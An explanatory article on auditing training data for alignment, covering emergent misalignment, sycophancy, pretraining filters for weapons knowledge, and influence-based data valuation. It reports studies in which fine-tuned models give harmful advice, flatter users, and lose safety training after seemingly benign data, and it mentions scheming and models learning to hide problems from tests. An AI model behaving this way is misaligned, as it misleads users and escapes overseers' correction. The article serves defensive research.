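# Can training data be audited for alignment without the model that will be trained on it?

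## What a dataset audit is asked to find

A dataset audit inspects training data to determine what it contains, or what training on it would do to a language model. Developers inspect data to catch toxic, manipulative or flattering behaviour before a model learns it, and outside auditors have begun asking to do the same. It is an open question whether auditing the data alone is enough. If harmful properties belong to the text itself, one audit covers every model later trained on it. But if they depend on how the text interacts with the model and the training method, the auditor also needs to know something about the target model, which is the model the developer will train on the audited data.

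Training data reaches a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any kind of writing, pleasant or not. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give it prompts with example answers and train it to imitate those answers. They usually count errors only on the answer, so the model learns to produce the answer but not the prompt. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

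In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the resulting model gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming, including telling some users to electrocute themselves. Broad bad behaviour after training on data with a narrow flaw is called emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a case as emergent misalignment only if the bad behaviour appears outside the subject of the training data and the model's conduct has changed, not just its competence.

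### Three questions about one reply

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and asks whether this isn't a bold and smart move. The chatbot calls it an excellent strategy and praises his instinct. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a similar question to test for sycophancy, which they describe as putting a user's agreement or validation ahead of accuracy. They also built a training set of 1,000 similar answers about business. The reply is therefore a realistic example of both what a model might say and what a developer might train on.

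An auditor who finds the reply in a dataset can judge whether it is sycophantic, and almost any reader would say it is. This judgement is a content label. It describes what the text says, and the auditor can make it without training a model.

The training effect is the change in a model's behaviour that comes from training on the whole dataset. It depends on how the dataset uses the sycophantic reply, even when the reply's words and content label stay the same. If the reply is the example answer in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate it and may become more sycophantic. But the reply could also appear in a prompt that asks what is wrong with it, followed by an example answer that names the fault. The model is then scored only on how well it names the fault, so it is trained to recognise sycophancy. In a preference pair, the reply could be the answer marked as worse, and training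 would push the model away from it.

Data valuation estimates how much a model's behaviour would change if the developer removed one reply, or a group of replies, from the dataset. Researchers usually do this with influence scores, which they compute for one particular model. If a dataset contains a thousand replies that flatter the user in the same way, training on it might make a model much more sycophantic, yet removing any single reply would change almost nothing, because the other 999 train the same behaviour. A reply can therefore be plainly sycophantic and belong to a dataset with a large training effect, yet have almost no value in this technical sense.

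The experiments give some reason not to infer a dataset's effect from a label on its content. For ten of their datasets, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 confirm that each answer contained a particular fault, and then had a GPT-5 monitor confirm that a safety reviewer would not flag the answer as unsafe. Both labels came from the same model and described the same text, but an auditor who had only the monitor's label would have passed every answer. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the datasets, each one increased the fault it contained and others too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found something similar with human writing. They made two training sets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as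 a reader would expect, but the upvoted answers also caused some.

### The training effect as a formula

The training effect can be written as a subtraction:

*E* = *B*(*M* after training on *D* with recipe *R*) − *B*(*M* before)

*D* is the dataset, *M* the target model and *R* the training recipe. *B* is the measured rate of some behaviour, such as the share of test questions on which the model flatters the user. *E* is the change in *B* when *M* is trained on *D* using *R*. If a model flatters on 5% of the questions before training and on 17% afterwards, *E* is 12 percentage points. In data valuation, the value of a part of *D* is *E* for the whole dataset minus *E* for the dataset without that part. A content label is defined without *M* or *R*, which makes it a tempting basis for audits.

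*E* may depend on every variable on the right-hand side. The relevant properties of the data are the content, number and order of the examples, and the proportion that carries the flaw. Those of the model are its size, its design, what it learned in earlier training and how well it behaved to begin with. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on the same thirteen datasets with the same settings. Averaged over the datasets, the shift towards sycophancy ranged from 0.000 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.438 for Ministral-3-14B, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible outcome. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so the figures include chance differences between runs. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may also be partly due to its unusual architecture, since the training method left most of one of its internal pathways untouched. If so, the result reflects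 the combination of model and recipe, and it makes little sense to attribute it to either one alone.

The recipe covers the training method, the learning rate (how far each step moves the model), the number of steps, the parts of the model that training may alter, the words on which errors count, and the random seed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Only two of the models became broadly misaligned on both seeds, and three more did so on just one. Those three are hard for an auditor because the outcome differed even though the data, the model and every deliberate setting were the same. The number of steps also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment until later. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment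 persona* (2026) isolates the recipe more directly by comparing two ways of training Qwen2.5 models on the same data, one that changes all of a model's weights and one that trains a small add-on to them.

That leaves *B*, which is easy to overlook. It includes the behaviour of interest, the test questions, the judge that scores the answers (normally another language model) and the threshold at which an answer counts as bad. Much of the literature uses eight questions from Betley's original work. When Domingues and colleagues asked their eight models these questions after training on insecure code, the average misalignment rate was 0.00. On their own tests, the same trained models showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Across the thirteen datasets, the two methods ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. An auditor who is asked which of two datasets is worse may therefore need to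 ask which test the client has in mind.

Researchers also differ on what to subtract when they measure an effect, so the effects reported in different papers are not directly comparable. Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's behaviour a little, so Chen and colleagues count an effect only if it is statistically significant and larger than the change they see when they train the same model on harmless questions and answers about subjects such as astronomy and geography. Schreiber and Goldstein compare the model trained on insecure code with a twin trained on secure code. Domingues and colleagues divide the plain difference, *E*, by the largest increase possible from the model's starting rate. A model that goes from 20% to 60% bad answers scores one half, and so does one that goes from 60% to 80%, although *E* is 40 points in the first case and 20 in the second. This adjustment matters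 most for deception, where their models started at rates between 46% and 70%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that neither the model nor the data alone determines the outcome of training. When one model was trained on several flawed datasets, its scores on individual questions differed too much between datasets for the starting model alone to explain them. But the model's internal state on reading a test question, recorded before the flawed training, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores across questions, so the result also depended partly on the starting model.

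### When a ranking carries over

An audit without the target model may still work, because *E* can change from model to model while the ranking of the datasets stays the same. For many purposes, a developer needs only the ranking. The invented numbers in the following example give the points of bad behaviour that each of two datasets, A and B, adds to each of two models.

| | Dataset | Model 1 | Model 2 |
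|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking carries over | A | 10 | 12 |
| | B | 2 | 4 |
| Ranking reverses | A | 10 | 2 |
| | B | 2 | 10 |

In the upper half of the table, A is worse than B by 8 points whichever model the developer trains. The models differ only in that model 2 is slightly more susceptible to everything, so an auditor who knew nothing about model 2 could still correctly identify A as the dataset to avoid. In the lower half, each dataset adds 6 points on average, so the averages give no basis for scoring one dataset above the other. Any score that ranks A above B is right for model 1 and wrong for model 2. Reading the text more carefully will not help, because the text is the same for both models.

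An intermediate case probably deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose dataset A adds 10 points to model 1 and 3 to model 2, while dataset B adds 2 and 1. A adds more than B for both models, but a developer who rejects any dataset that adds more than 5 points should reject A for model 1 and accept it for model 2. An audit can therefore rank datasets the same way for every model and still need to know the model to decide whether a dataset passes.

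Which of these cases the real world resembles is an empirical question, and Chen and colleagues have estimated how much of the variation is associated with the data, the model and the particular pairing of the two. The wide spread that Domingues and colleagues found between models does not settle the question, because their figure for each model is an average over all thirteen datasets, and both halves of the table are compatible with large differences in averages.

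### Grades of independence

"Without the model" can mean several things in practice, depending on what the auditor touches.

The strictest grade uses no model. People read samples of the data, or a simple program counts words from a fixed list. The middle grade uses other models but not the target. The auditor may use a reader model, which is any model used to inspect data, to label or summarise the text, or may train a small stand-in model on the dataset and see how it changes. In the loosest grade, the auditor uses the target but does not train it. The auditor could feed it the dataset and record its activations (the internal numbers it computes while reading), or ask it the test questions to see how it behaves before training. An auditor who trains the target on the data is measuring *E* directly instead of predicting it.

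Real systems mix the grades. Chen and colleagues have GPT-5 examine a dataset of 1,000 examples with search and sampling tools and write a report of at most 200 words. They produce the report once and reuse it for every target model, which puts it in the middle grade. Their full forecasting system also uses the target's rate of bad answers before training. This puts the system in the loosest grade, though only narrowly, because that rate has little effect on the final forecast. They nevertheless write that the system works "without touching the target model".

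The grades describe what evidence an auditor uses, not whether the verdict holds for other models. Someone with a word list might produce a ranking that is right for every model, and an auditor who studies one target closely might learn something true only of that target.

### Why anyone wants an independent audit

The simplest reason to audit a dataset without the model is that datasets stay in use longer than models. Anyone can use UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to fine-tune current or future models. Few people would audit it if they had to start again for each one.

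Cost is another reason to audit data before training. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning was the largest expense in building their benchmark, and they trained only 154 of the 240 possible pairings between twelve models and twenty datasets. These were small runs on small datasets. Checking only after training also means that a misaligned model has to exist before anyone can catch it. The developer can then apply more safety training, but Chen and colleagues warn that doing this repeatedly may fit the model to the tests that exposed the problem, or even train it to hide the problem.

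Outside auditors may get to see training data when they cannot get the model. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research argues that independent bodies should examine how developers train their most advanced systems. The organisation studies scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and doubts that tests of the finished model will always reveal it. It also doubts that developers have enough incentive to look for scheming, or that the public has reason to believe them when they report finding none. Its proposed assessments include tests of intermediate versions of the model, which require no access to data; inspections of the data, which cover fine-tuning examples and the tasks and rewards used in later training; and reviews of the developer's decisions during training. If a company will not show its data, Apollo Research suggests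 that the auditor send grading prompts, which the developer would run on the data before reporting the scores. It concedes that an auditor would struggle to refine those prompts without seeing some of the raw text.

Apollo Research argues for outside access to training data but does not claim that the data is enough. One of its proposed pilot projects starts with two neighbouring versions of a model that behave differently, and only then inspects the data used in training between the two.

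A more sweeping proposal, Plan A, came out in the same month from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as calling for a delay of superintelligence until 2040. The blog Planned Obsolescence summarises it as an arms control deal between the United States and China. The version the project favours would open nearly all research and code to the public but keep significant fractions of the training data inside the datacentres, along with the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the plan somewhat when they cite it as a regime that would publish training data but not weights.

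An outsider who receives only data under an arrangement like these can work only at the strictest or the middle grade. If the developer also lets the outsider question the target before training, the outsider can do part of what the loosest grade allows, but would normally still have no access to activations.

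## The view that harmful content can be read from the text

For some kinds of harm, reading the dataset may be enough for an outsider who doesn't have the model. A paper that explains how a virus became more infectious contains the same explanation whichever model trains on it, and any model capable of learning from the paper could learn that explanation. No model can recall a fact that its training data neither states nor implies, so removing the paper should keep the explanation from every model trained on the dataset afterward, as long as no other document states or implies it.

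One scan could then be used for many models, and it takes little computation compared with training even one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) estimates that building and running its most compute-intensive filter took 0.83% of the computation needed to train a single model with 6.9 billion parameters.

People can also dispute that filter's results. Its first stage is a list of 6,178 terms, and a published sample of a hundred includes "filoviruses", the family to which Ebola belongs, but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". A biologist who thinks "bioinformatics" is a poor sign of weapons research can point to the word and ask for its removal. A score that comes from the internal workings of one model is much harder to dispute.

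Most developers already filter their pretraining data, though lightly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual filters as simple rules that catch a small amount of harmful material, such as pages from particular web addresses or explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developers of the language model Beam removed "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information, and left detectors for individual harms for later.

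### From a definition to a filtered corpus

Filtering means removing, before training, the data that a rule, classifier or score marks as unwanted, so it starts with a definition of "unwanted". Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wrote a "constitution" defining the knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that they wanted to keep out of Anthropic's models. O'Brien and colleagues based their definition on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to bioweapons but harmless enough to publish. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train were too small to show any dangerous ability.

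The researchers then need labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 papers on the target subject and 66,360 on general biology. The web contains much besides scientific papers, so they had one language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and another label about 75,000 web pages. The Anthropic team had no labelled documents and generated its own. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary science questions for the harmless examples. For the harmful ones, it put weapons-related questions to a version trained to be helpful without refusing.

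With these examples they can train or test a classifier. Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried six methods, ranging from a search for listed names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document. They compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that get flagged) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Sonnet scored 0.96 and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model. To save money, O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for the terms on their list, then ran their classifier, a small language model, only on documents that contained at least two of them.

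The classifier gives each document a score, and the developer sets the threshold for removal. In the last phase of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues removed 2.02% of documents with a threshold of 0.5 and 4.96% with a threshold of 0.0105. The documents and their scores were the same both times. A reader who disputes such a filter may therefore object to the developer's tolerance for risk rather than to the classifier's scores.

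Most filters discard entire flagged documents. Rathi and Radford instead filter individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. They either let the model read a medical token without training it to predict that token, or replace the token with a blank. They work at this level because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English pages that contained occasional French phrases. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also rewrite unsafe text as an alternative to removing it.

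To test the filter, the researchers train one model on the filtered corpus and an otherwise identical model on the same amount of text from the original corpus. They then compare the two on the unwanted subject and on harmless ones. This is a retraining test, which checks a judgement about data by removing the flagged text, training again and measuring the model's behaviour. It shows whether the audit was right for the particular model the researchers trained.

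### When harmful documents are rare

A classifier that performs very well in testing can be wrong about most of the documents it flags in a real corpus. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 documents are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful documents and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9,000 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so about 85% of the flagged documents would be harmless.

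| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

About 15% of the 58,500 flagged documents are harmful, and 1,000 harmful documents remain in the corpus. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of about 95% and an F1 score of 0.92. Its F1 score in this corpus is 0.26 because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

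The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* seems to be a case of this. On a test set in which a little over a third of the documents were on the target subject, it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. These results do not show how precise the list was in the corpus, because target documents were far more common in the test set and many of the others there were difficult cases, such as general biology papers. But the number of documents removed allows a rough estimate. The list alone flagged 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents. When the researchers also ran the classifier and removed only documents it scored above 0.5, the share fell to 0.94%. If the classifier was right, only about one in nine of the flagged documents was on the target subject.

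How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged documents. A developer with plenty of text can do without 5% of the harmless documents, although most of those lost will be on subjects close to the harmful one. A filter for weapons biology, for example, is more likely to wrongly flag a biology textbook than a cookbook. But an auditor who reported all 58,500 flagged documents to a supplier as harmful would be wrong about 85% of them.

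The effect of the 1,000 documents that the classifier missed could also depend on the model's size. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. If so, the same scan could protect a small model but not a large one.

### What the filtered models lost and kept

Anthropic's result is the most modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, at what they call a medium size. Filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's lead over guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge.

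They also tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifier with the best F1 score, check documents as a second step. Models trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without any filtering. The researchers suspect that their machine-written test documents differed too much from real web pages. They found out that the classifier with the highest test score didn't produce the best filter only by retraining models on the filtered data.

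O'Brien and colleagues got a larger effect with a blunter filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with two or more listed terms. On biology questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, where random guessing would score 25%. When the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, no better than chance. The average over four general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

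The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing biology when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. However, the filtered models could answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so reading the corpus can help predict what a model will know from memory, but not what it could do with a search engine.

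Removing tokens had the largest effect. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, the largest model scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and no measurable ability in other subjects. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". At predicting medical text, the largest model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reuse a scan on larger models.

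However, when the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter noticeably weaker. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also removed more harmless text and made the model somewhat worse at everything else.

These experiments support the claim that knowledge is in the text, but they only partly test the claim that one scan serves every model. Rathi and Radford varied the size of their models about thirtyfold but kept the basic design, while O'Brien and colleagues kept both size and design fixed. Size may matter, because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, if trained for long enough, benefit from text that developers would normally discard as poor. That result concerns low-quality text rather than weapons research, but it shows that the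 right list of documents to exclude can depend on the model's size.

The training recipe affects even what a model knows. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on a filtered corpus and added steps meant to suppress medical knowledge between the ordinary training steps. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. An auditor who inspected the filtered corpus could not tell these two models apart.

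### Knowledge and dispositions

All three filtering studies removed knowledge of a subject. A developer worried about sycophancy wants to remove a behavioral tendency, and it is not obvious that filtering can do this. Rathi and Radford think their results probably extend to misalignment. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or sabotage their work.

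O'Brien and colleagues are more doubtful. They suspect filtering worked for them because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. A model cannot name the mutation that made a virus airborne unless that fact was in its training data or it can work it out. But it can tell a user that his plan is brilliant without any special facts, and almost any large collection of human writing contains praise and agreement. Attempts to filter out toxicity have had mixed results, which fits this explanation.

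Some dispositions seem to come partly from identifiable documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They used keywords to filter out discussion of AI and unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, removing 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then gave 6.9-billion-parameter models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. On the main set, the model trained on filtered data chose the misaligned option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

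This is good evidence that reading can find text that influences a disposition, although the researchers trained each model only once and tested it on simple two-way choices. But the filter removed a whole subject, including harmless discussion, so the result does not show that an auditor could have picked out the documents responsible. Adding text also worked better than removing it. When the researchers left the corpus unfiltered and added stories and articles about AI behaving well, amounting to about 1% of the training text, the rate of misaligned choices fell to 9%. Adding material about AI behaving badly raised it to 51%. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, however, the model trained on the extra bad examples chose the misaligned option less often than the one trained without them. An auditor who labelled those documents harmful would therefore have correctly predicted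 their effect on the pretrained model but not on the finished one.

Sycophancy is harder to locate. Reading works when every example answer displays the fault, as in the sycophantic business advice that Chen, Lee and colleagues wrote for their forecasting experiments, but ordinary training data is rarely so uniform. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models for sycophancy in three ways at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. After pretraining alone, the models already sided with the user's stated opinion in over 70% of cases, where an even split would be 50%.

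They also looked for the training data responsible for the sycophancy. In each finished model, they found a pattern of activations that distinguished agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the training data produced it. The four highest-scoring datasets were always from supervised fine-tuning. These datasets might give an auditor somewhere to start, but the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone, because the highest-scoring examples were often about named people and full of words such as "glad" and "pleased". The researchers also did not remove these datasets and train again, so they have not shown that the datasets caused the sycophancy.

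The clearest evidence against this view comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, for instance with "Are you sure?" For OLMo 3 7B, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Yet among the roughly 260,000 preference pairs, they found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model gave in to a user who was wrong. A language model used to judge the answers found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. From this evidence, an auditor reading the content would have expected preference training to make the model slightly less agreeable, if it changed anything.

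The two groups disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training, on a test that also challenges correct answers. Their test uses different questions and a series of increasingly forceful objections, which may explain why the model already gave in so often before this stage. Both groups found that sycophancy fell slightly during preference training in Tülu 3, another open model. Neither group found a small set of documents that an auditor could remove. Blank and colleagues estimate that OLMo's developers could have discarded over 70% of the preference data without reducing sycophancy.

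The researchers trace the effect to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the better answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the worse. The large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one, and preference training apparently passed on this difference along with the difference in quality. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%, though the answers were unchanged. They trained models on answers from different pairs of models, and the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models in each pair accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the result. An auditor could calculate that ratio from a record of which model wrote each answer, but would be unlikely to guess it from the answers.

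## The view that harm depends on the model being trained

Fine-tuning data in which a reader would find little wrong can make a model sycophantic, and it can also weaken the model's safety training. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model that initially gave no fully harmful answer to any of their 520 harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, after removing openly harmful material. After training on 100 random examples, the model gave fully harmful answers to 13% of the requests. When they instead chose the 100 examples whose activations in the model most resembled those of ten known harmful examples, the figure was 71%, compared with 66% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

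Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) later checked the Alpaca selection with Llama Guard, a model that labels harmful text, and it flagged none of the examples. The same examples also did far less damage to newer models. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help with something harmful), He and colleagues' model averaged 4.0 after training on them. Three newer models that Wang and colleagues trained on the selection averaged between 1.04 and 1.59 on the same 520 requests. The two groups used different judges and training settings, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

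Wang and colleagues think the damage depends on how much the example answer differs from what the model would have done with the prompt before training. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers paired such questions with ordinary, harmless answers, and Llama Guard again flagged nothing in the data. Training on these pairs taught the models to answer questions they had refused. The change carried over to requests that really were harmful, and the three models' averages rose to between 2.08 and 2.82.

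Wang and colleagues also made four small datasets with identical answers but differently worded questions. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four datasets. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, in the same order. They trained only once on each dataset. A large distance was not always enough to cause harm, because a model could sometimes fit the answers by learning a narrow rule about the training questions. A careful reader might have noticed that some questions sounded more alarming than others, but would still have needed to know which ones this model refuses. That is why they built a separate version of their main dataset for each model.

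The general claim is that training changes a model only where the data differs from what the model already does. Calculus shows how the same text could then have opposite effects on two models.

### From a training step to an influence score

During fine-tuning, the model assigns a probability to each successive token of the example answer. Its loss on the answer is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token to which the model gave a 99% chance adds 0.01 to the loss, and a token to which it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. The gradient of the loss, written ∇*L*, is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. A simple training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient:

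change in weights = −*η* ∇*L*

where *η* is the step size, or learning rate.

To work out what this step does to a behaviour, an auditor needs a measure of the behaviour that varies smoothly with the weights. The share of test questions on which a model flatters the user will not do, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it exactly where it was. Researchers therefore use a substitute, *f*, such as the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of flattering answers. The gradient ∇*f* lists how fast *f* rises with each weight. For a small step, *f* changes by roughly the change in each weight times the matching entry in ∇*f*, added up over all the weights. This sum is a dot product:

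change in *f* ≈ −*η* (∇*f* · ∇*L*)

A negative dot product means that the example increases the behaviour, and a positive one means that it reduces it.

Suppose two models have only two weights each, and an auditor scores the same example for both with a step size of 0.1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the behaviour, ∇*f* | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gradient of the example's loss, ∇*L* | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) |
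| Dot product | −2 | 1 |
| Change in the weights | (0.2, −0.1) | (−0.1, −0.2) |
| Change in the behaviour | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In both models, the behaviour depends only on the first weight. Training on the example raises that weight in model 1 and lowers it in model 2, so the same text makes one model more flattering and the other less.

This could happen with a mildly approving reply to the man who wants to put his savings into high-risk investments. Learning to imitate the reply would make model 1 more flattering if it normally warns such users, and model 2 less flattering if it normally tells them they are geniuses. A reader could correctly label the reply as slightly sycophantic and still be wrong about its effect on model 2. The numbers are invented and are not evidence of how often real models differ in this way.

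The loss also makes the idea of departing from what the model already does more exact. As the model's probability for an answer approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, so training on that answer changes almost nothing. A model is rarely that certain, but if the example answers are random samples of its own output, their gradients average out to zero over many answers, even though any one of them would move the weights a little.

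He and colleagues used gradients as well as activations to choose their examples. They measured the loss on known harmful answers, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give them, so in their version a positive dot product is the warning sign. The simplest form of the score ranked the data badly. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to the harmful ones led to fully harmful answers on 47% of requests, compared with 53% for the 100 least similar. The researchers suspected that the score reflected something unrelated to harm, so they subtracted each example's similarity to safe refusals of the same requests. The figures then became 67% for the top of the ranking and 4% for the bottom.

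### Allowing for the other training data

The dot product describes a single step from the model's current weights. An auditor usually wants to know how the fully trained model would differ if one example had been missing or had counted for more. Measuring this directly means retraining the model once for every example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced to modern machine learning a way to estimate the difference without retraining, which statisticians had developed for simpler models.

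The shortcut assumes that training has reached the bottom of a valley, where the average gradient over all the training examples is zero. Now give one example a little extra weight, *ε*. Its gradient pulls the model's weights away from the bottom, and the other examples pull them back more strongly the further they move. The strength of this resistance depends on how steeply the average loss curves in each direction, and the Hessian, *H*, is the table of numbers that records the curvature. The weights settle where the two pulls balance, after a move of −*ε* *H*⁻¹∇*L*. The influence score is the resulting change in the behaviour per unit of extra weight:

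influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*

Removing the example from a dataset of *n* examples corresponds to setting *ε* to −1/*n*.

The inverse Hessian thus shrinks the example's effect in directions where the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. If the loss in model 1 has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the example's influence falls from 2 to 0.5. When the two weights affect the loss jointly, the correction can reverse the sign of the influence. An example's influence therefore depends on both the model and the other training data, which an auditor who inspects the example alone does not have.

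For a model with seven billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a compact approximation to compute scores for models with up to 52 billion weights. Other researchers treat the curvature as the same in every direction, which reduces the score to the plain dot product.

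### Data Shapley and the HH-RLHF audit

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example while keeping all the others. This can be misleading when examples duplicate each other, because removing any one of the thousand flattering replies makes little difference while the rest remain. Data Shapley handles duplicates with a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. If records are added to a training set one at a time, a record's Shapley value is the change in the trained model's score when that record is added, averaged over all possible orders.

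Suppose either of two identical records would raise flattery by 10 points, and having both would raise it no further. Removing one while keeping the other changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0. Data Shapley instead averages what a record adds over all the orders in which the records could be added. Each record adds 10 points in the half of the orders where it comes before its duplicate and nothing in the other half, so its value is 5.

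The exact calculation requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, and even twenty records have more than a million subsets. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, avoid training by placing records in the model's prompt. For each record, they find the 15 others with the most similar prompts. They measure the log-probability that the model gives the record's label with no examples in the prompt, then again with each of these neighbours in turn as the only example. If adding a neighbour lowers the label's probability from 60% to 20%, the log-probability drops by 1.1, which suggests that the two records conflict.

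This takes 16 passes through the model per record. On 200 test records, the single-neighbour scores had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with a fuller Shapley calculation that showed the model several neighbours at a time. But both calculations measure the effect of putting examples in a prompt, so their agreement does not establish that either matches the effect of training.

Song and colleagues used the method to audit HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. They scored all 160,800 training pairs in under ten hours on one graphics processor, and estimate that a Shapley calculation by retraining would take at least 2,600 hours. They flagged the 8,500 pairs whose labels reacted most unusually to their neighbours, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each with its most contradictory neighbour. Gemini judged 32% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled,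 compared with 15% of random pairs. Some of the errors were safety inversions, in which a rater had preferred a harmful instruction to a refusal.

The score that found faulty pairs in HH-RLHF measured how much a pair's neighbours changed the model's confidence in that pair's own label. The score closest to a Shapley value measured how much a pair helped the model predict its neighbours' labels. It found faulty HH-RLHF pairs no better than chance, though it did work on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people had graded single answers. The success on HH-RLHF therefore supports using the target model to look for inconsistent labels, but gives little support to Shapley values themselves.

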